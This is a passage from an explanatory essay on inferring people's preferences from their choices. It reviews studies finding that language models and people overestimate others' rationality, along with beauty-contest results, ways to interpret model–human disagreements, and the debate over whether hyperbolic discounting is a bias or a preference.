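These figures measure accuracy, unlike the 0.98 for candies. The "true" preference is an estimate from behaviour, but it doesn't depend on one kind of evidence, since estimates from the choosers' decision times alone correlated at 0.83 with estimates from their choices alone. The task is also much easier than the one with the lunches, because the choosers knew exactly what they were choosing and received no tempting offers. The study therefore doesn't show whether observers could separate a preference from a false belief or a lapse.

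To test whether observers infer beliefs and plans correctly, researchers would need walkers whose beliefs and plans they had recorded. They could tell some walkers that a shop was open and others that it was closed, ask all of them where they meant to eat, and then show observers only the routes. The researchers would then know what each walker believed and planned, but not which of two conflicting wishes was the walker's real preference.

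### Do people think others are more rational than they are?

If people share a mistaken view of one another, a model's inferences could closely match theirs and still be wrong about the person being observed. The obvious candidate for such a mistake is overestimating how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* that both people and language models make it.

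In their first task, Liu and colleagues asked five language models to predict what a participant would choose between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The 9,831 problems came from a large collection of human choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always takes the gamble with the higher average payout. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61, and the best of the five models reached 0.64. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

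Liu and colleagues also gave language models Jern and colleagues' ranking task. The models compared the 47 choices two at a time, for a total of 1,081 comparisons, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models, like people, expect others to act rationally, and that this expectation doesn't match how people act.

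The results for language models are striking, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about people. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles. They base their claims about people on earlier work, including experiments by Jern and colleagues. They describe those experiments as showing that people see others as almost perfectly rational, but the experiments don't quite show this.

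In their third experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare pairs of choices that would be equally informative if choosers always took what they liked best. For example, Rachel takes X over A several times, while Lee does so once. If Rachel never errs, her repeated choices add no information. In all eight comparisons, people on average judged one choice or set of choices to be stronger evidence, as they should if choices are partly random. This shows that they weren't assuming perfect choice based on the visible options alone, though they may have thought that choosers had hidden reasons, such as wanting variety, rather than that they made mistakes. The 0.98 correlation doesn't show whether people expected mistakes either, since a model with perfect choosers makes nearly the same predictions for the original ranking.

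The two tasks also use different standards of rationality. Someone who takes a certain $45 over a 50% chance of $100 chooses the lower average payout, but may sensibly value the first $45 more than the next $55. In the candy task, choosers can have any preferences, and an observer only has to assume that they usually choose what they prefer. A person could assume this about candy and still correctly predict that most people will take the certain $45.

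The language models' figure of 0.94 could be high even if they didn't expect everyone to follow the average-payout rule. If 65% of people chose the gamble with the higher average payout on every problem, the best prediction for any single person would always be that gamble, and the predictions would match the rule perfectly. Eberhardt and Danks described the same problem with comparing a share of people to a model's probability. Liu and colleagues avoided it in another version of the task by having the language models predict the share of people choosing each gamble. The correlations with average payout were only slightly lower, so the main finding still holds.

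All five language models were from 2024. Several studies have since tested newer models on related tasks, though not on the same gambles and rankings. One is the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, everyone picks 0. Real players usually pick higher numbers, so a player who overestimates their reasoning picks too low and loses. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude lose by picking too low, against both first-year students and experienced scientists.

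*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran the game with 20 models against records of human players. The best won 17% of their sessions. Whether that is good depends on how many people were playing, since an average player in a group of ten wins 10%. The differences between models are easier to interpret. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, won 17%, while the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 8% and 10%. This would fit if longer reasoning led a model to overestimate how much its opponents reason. But Claude Opus 5 won 16%, and we can't tell from a win rate whether the losing guesses were too low or too high.

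Other studies compare people's choices with those that models make when playing a human role or answering for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), leading reasoning models made close to rational choices between risky options, whereas people were much less consistent about losses than about gains. Huang and colleagues found that the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the spread in human answers. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) simulated job applicants choosing between an ordinary office job and one with different working arrangements. As the pay gap changed, real applicants shifted gradually from one job to the other, but language models switched abruptly.

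If one applicant would give up at most $1 an hour to work from home and another would give up $4, the group's choices shift gradually as the pay cut grows, even though neither applicant makes a mistake. Saxena and colleagues removed an estimate of careless answers before they drew the human curve. A language model that switches abruptly may therefore predict a typical applicant well but underestimate how much applicants differ, without overestimating how rational they are.

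### Where people allow for weakness

In other experiments, people allowed generously for error. Alanqary and colleagues' participants could tell which gem an agent wanted even after the agent had wasted the key it needed. Fedyk's participants expected strangers to put off tedious work, and subjects in the lunch study accepted temptation as an explanation.

Both sets of findings can be true if people allow for others' weakness but underestimate it. Fedyk's figures fit this explanation, with a β of 0.82 in people's own choices and 0.87 in their predictions about strangers. People therefore expected about 70% of the actual present bias, whereas they would have expected none if they had assumed that others were rational.

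The tasks also differ in whether an observer can see a mistake. An agent stuck behind a second locked door has obviously made one, but an observer can always explain the choice of a lower-paying gamble as a preference for safety. An observer who sees a single choice, with no plan before it and no regret after it, has little reason to think it was a mistake.

Familiarity probably matters too. Almost everyone has missed a deadline or watched a friend miss one, but few people have seen many others choose between a 40% chance of $17 and a guaranteed $6.

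Framing can change people's answers even when the structure of a task stays the same. Jern and colleagues used the same 47 choices for candies and for shocks. On average, individual rankings correlated with the group's average ranking at 0.90 for candies but 0.76 for shocks. In the lunch study, the response format may also have affected how often people mentioned temptation, although the background information changed too.

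These explanations are hard to separate by comparing studies that used different people and questions. A direct test would ask the same observers about familiar and unfamiliar choices, with and without visible signs of a mistake. The observers would predict what share of people take the better option in each choice, and researchers would compare the predictions with the actual shares. Suppose 70% of people take the better option and observers predict 85%. Under the softmax rule, the noise parameter α is proportional to the logarithm of the odds. That logarithm is 0.85 for the real choices and 1.73 for the predicted ones, so the observers would be treating people as about twice as reliable as they are.

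An error of that kind affects how confident an observer is more than which preference they infer. In the canteen example, an observer who assumed a higher α still inferred a preference for soup, but was more certain of it after seeing one choice. Observers who differ only in this way might rank a series of choices in the same order, so a rank correlation wouldn't detect the error. The same overconfidence would do more harm to inferences about a smoker, because her errors are all in the same direction.

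### What a disagreement may mean

When a model's inferences differ from people's, the difference often helps researchers decide what to test next. Their first instinct may be to fix the model or report a human bias, but either could be a mistake.

People may be using a cue that the model lacks. If a walker stands outside the doughnut shop for a minute before going in, onlookers can see that the decision was close. The lunch model records only the steps, so its estimates are the same whether the walker paused or decided instantly. Bavard and colleagues' results confirm that people can use decision times, but such a cue may not matter much, because adding decision times didn't improve observers' estimates at all when the choices were already visible. A researcher who suspects a missing cue should therefore remove it from what people see and check whether the disagreement goes away.

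The model may also be wrong about which options the chooser had. In the experiment with the squirrel puppet, children who saw it take red discs from a box of only red discs still chose a red disc for it somewhat more often than Lucas and colleagues' model predicted. In the model, the puppet could only take red discs, so taking them was no evidence that it preferred red. But the puppet could have refused to take anything. Adding one unseen alternative to the model brought its predictions closer to the children's answers. The original mismatch was small enough to be chance, so the closer fit isn't strong evidence for the new version. Researchers could test the new version by telling children that the puppet has to take something. If it is right, the children should then stop favoring red discs when they choose for the puppet.

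Or the two sides may start from different priors. In a study by Repacholi and Gopnik that Lucas and colleagues discuss, toddlers watched an adult enjoy raw broccoli and show disgust at crackers, which the toddlers themselves preferred. When the adult asked for some food, 69% of the 18-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 12.5% of the 14-month-olds', though the lower figure comes from only about eight children. Lucas and colleagues argue that a child who has seen few choices, mostly by family members with similar tastes, has good reason to favour the simple theory that everyone likes the same things. With more observations, the theory that tastes differ becomes more probable. In their simulations, a Bayesian learner shifts from the first theory to the second as it observes more choices.

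Finally, people may be wrong, but a difference from the model is not enough to show this. Pöppel and Kopp could call their onlookers mistaken because they knew which players had not yet learned where the exits led. Bavard and colleagues could do so because they had measured the choosers' preferences. Their observers did almost as well as an ideal Bayesian learner when they saw choices, but much worse than the learner when they saw only decision times. The decision times contained the necessary information and the right answers were known, so the shortfall can be attributed to the observers. When the chooser is imaginary, as in the lunch study, researchers cannot show in this way that people are wrong.

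### Is discounting a bias or a preference?

Even if a model is right about how a person chooses, and people agree with it, whether its answer captures what is good for that person depends on what counts as a preference. Evans and colleagues list hyperbolic discounting, along with false beliefs, among the ways people depart from optimal choice. In their model, an agent's preference is the total utility of an outcome before any discounting.

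The best argument for using undiscounted utility as the standard comes from people's own plans. Alice sets out for the café and changes her mind only when the doughnut is in front of her. Beth takes a longer route to keep herself from doing the same. If wanting the doughnut in that moment were what mattered, Beth would be acting against her own interests whenever she took the longer route. Undiscounted utility also gives one answer for the whole walk, rather than one that can change at each step as it does with discounting.

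A philosophical argument supports the same conclusion. A pleasant lunch is just as pleasant if it happens tomorrow, so a person who cares about their whole life should give each part of it equal weight. Frank Ramsey took this view in 1928, when he worked out how much a nation should save, and regarded discounting later enjoyments as a failure of imagination. Derek Parfit later questioned whether a person must care equally about every future self. Someone may be only weakly connected, through memories and aims, to the person they will be in forty years, and they could reasonably care less about that future self as the connection weakens.

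The argument from plans supports less than it seems to, because people can discount the future in their plans too. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter from the euro example, with k = 0.1 per day, can have €30 on day 40 or a smaller payment on day 30, and that euros are utility. The table shows what they choose if asked on day 0 and on day 30, and which option has more undiscounted utility.

| Payment on day 30 | Choice on day 0 | Choice on day 30 | More undiscounted utility |
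|---|---|---|---|
| €12 | Wait for €30 | Wait for €30 | €30 |
| €20 | Wait for €30 | Take €20 | €30 |
| €26 | Take €26 | Take €26 | €30 |

With €20, the undiscounted standard matches the person's plan but not their later change of mind. With €26, it conflicts with the plan as well. The person didn't want to wait on either day 0 or day 30, so nothing in their behaviour suggests temptation. An observer who wants only to correct lapses could use the day-0 choices as the standard, or remove β from a beta-delta model and keep δ. Removing all discounting corrects impatience itself, which needs a separate argument such as Ramsey's.

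In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the whole approach of correcting people's choices to find out what they really want. They argue that economists who do this assume a rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

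They imagine someone with perfect information, attention and self-control in a cafeteria. This person might still feel more like cake when the cake is at the front of the display, and more like fruit when the fruit is. Feeling like cake isn't a conclusion from premises, so it can't be a mistake in reasoning. Removing every error would then leave two preferences and no way to tell which is the true one.

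The lunch model has the structure they describe, a stable utility function surrounded by false beliefs, discounting and noise. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes the objection harder to dismiss, because we can't tell from behaviour alone what belongs to the utility function and what belongs to the planner. An agent with fixed utilities and hyperbolic discounting makes the same choices as one whose utilities change as a meal gets closer, so calling the first description correct is a value judgement.

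Even so, Alice makes at least one error whichever of her wishes matters more, because she expects to eat at the café and then doesn't. Beth forecasts correctly. A critic of inner rational agents can therefore accept that Naive agents make a mistake while denying that hyperbolic discounting is a mistake.

In his reply *On the Econ within*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman denied that economists who correct preferences must assume an inner rational agent. He argued that what a person would prefer without certain errors can be useful evidence about what will benefit them, whether or not that preference already exists in their mind. A doctor can ask what a patient would choose if they understood the side effects, and doesn't have to believe that a fully informed patient is hidden inside them. This reply works well for false beliefs, where most people agree on what the error is, but for cravings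 and impatience somebody still has to argue that there is an error.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had proposed a way to avoid most of that argument. Their standard uses only choices and doesn't assume a utility function behind them. One option is better for a person than another if, when both are available, the person sometimes chooses the first and never chooses the second. If the person chooses differently under different conditions, such as at different times, the standard doesn't rank the two options. An analyst may leave out a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, as Carla did when she set out for a closed noodle shop.

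In the euro example, if both the day-0 and the day-30 choices count, this standard recommends waiting when the early payment is below €15, such as €12, and taking it when it is above €24, such as €26. It doesn't rank the two options for amounts in between, such as €20.

Critics can object that the standard gives no ranking when choices conflict, as they do under temptation, which is when people most need advice. It can also become as controversial as the approach it replaces once analysts exclude some choices. An analyst who counts a craving as a misunderstanding can discard the choices made during it and favor the plan, but Fred, the smoker who knows the risks and what cravings are like, doesn't seem to misunderstand anything. Defenders can answer that leaving a gap is better than inventing a ranking, and that a range is often enough to act on. For example, an adviser can know that €12 is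 too little without settling the €20 case.

These standards lead to different kinds of help. A helper who relies on undiscounted utility would keep Alice away from the doughnut shop. One who follows Bernheim and Rangel, and counts her choices both at home and at the door, cannot rank the café against the doughnut. But before she leaves, either helper could tell her that she will give in if she takes the short route. With the numbers used for her walk, she would then take the long way to the café, as Beth does.
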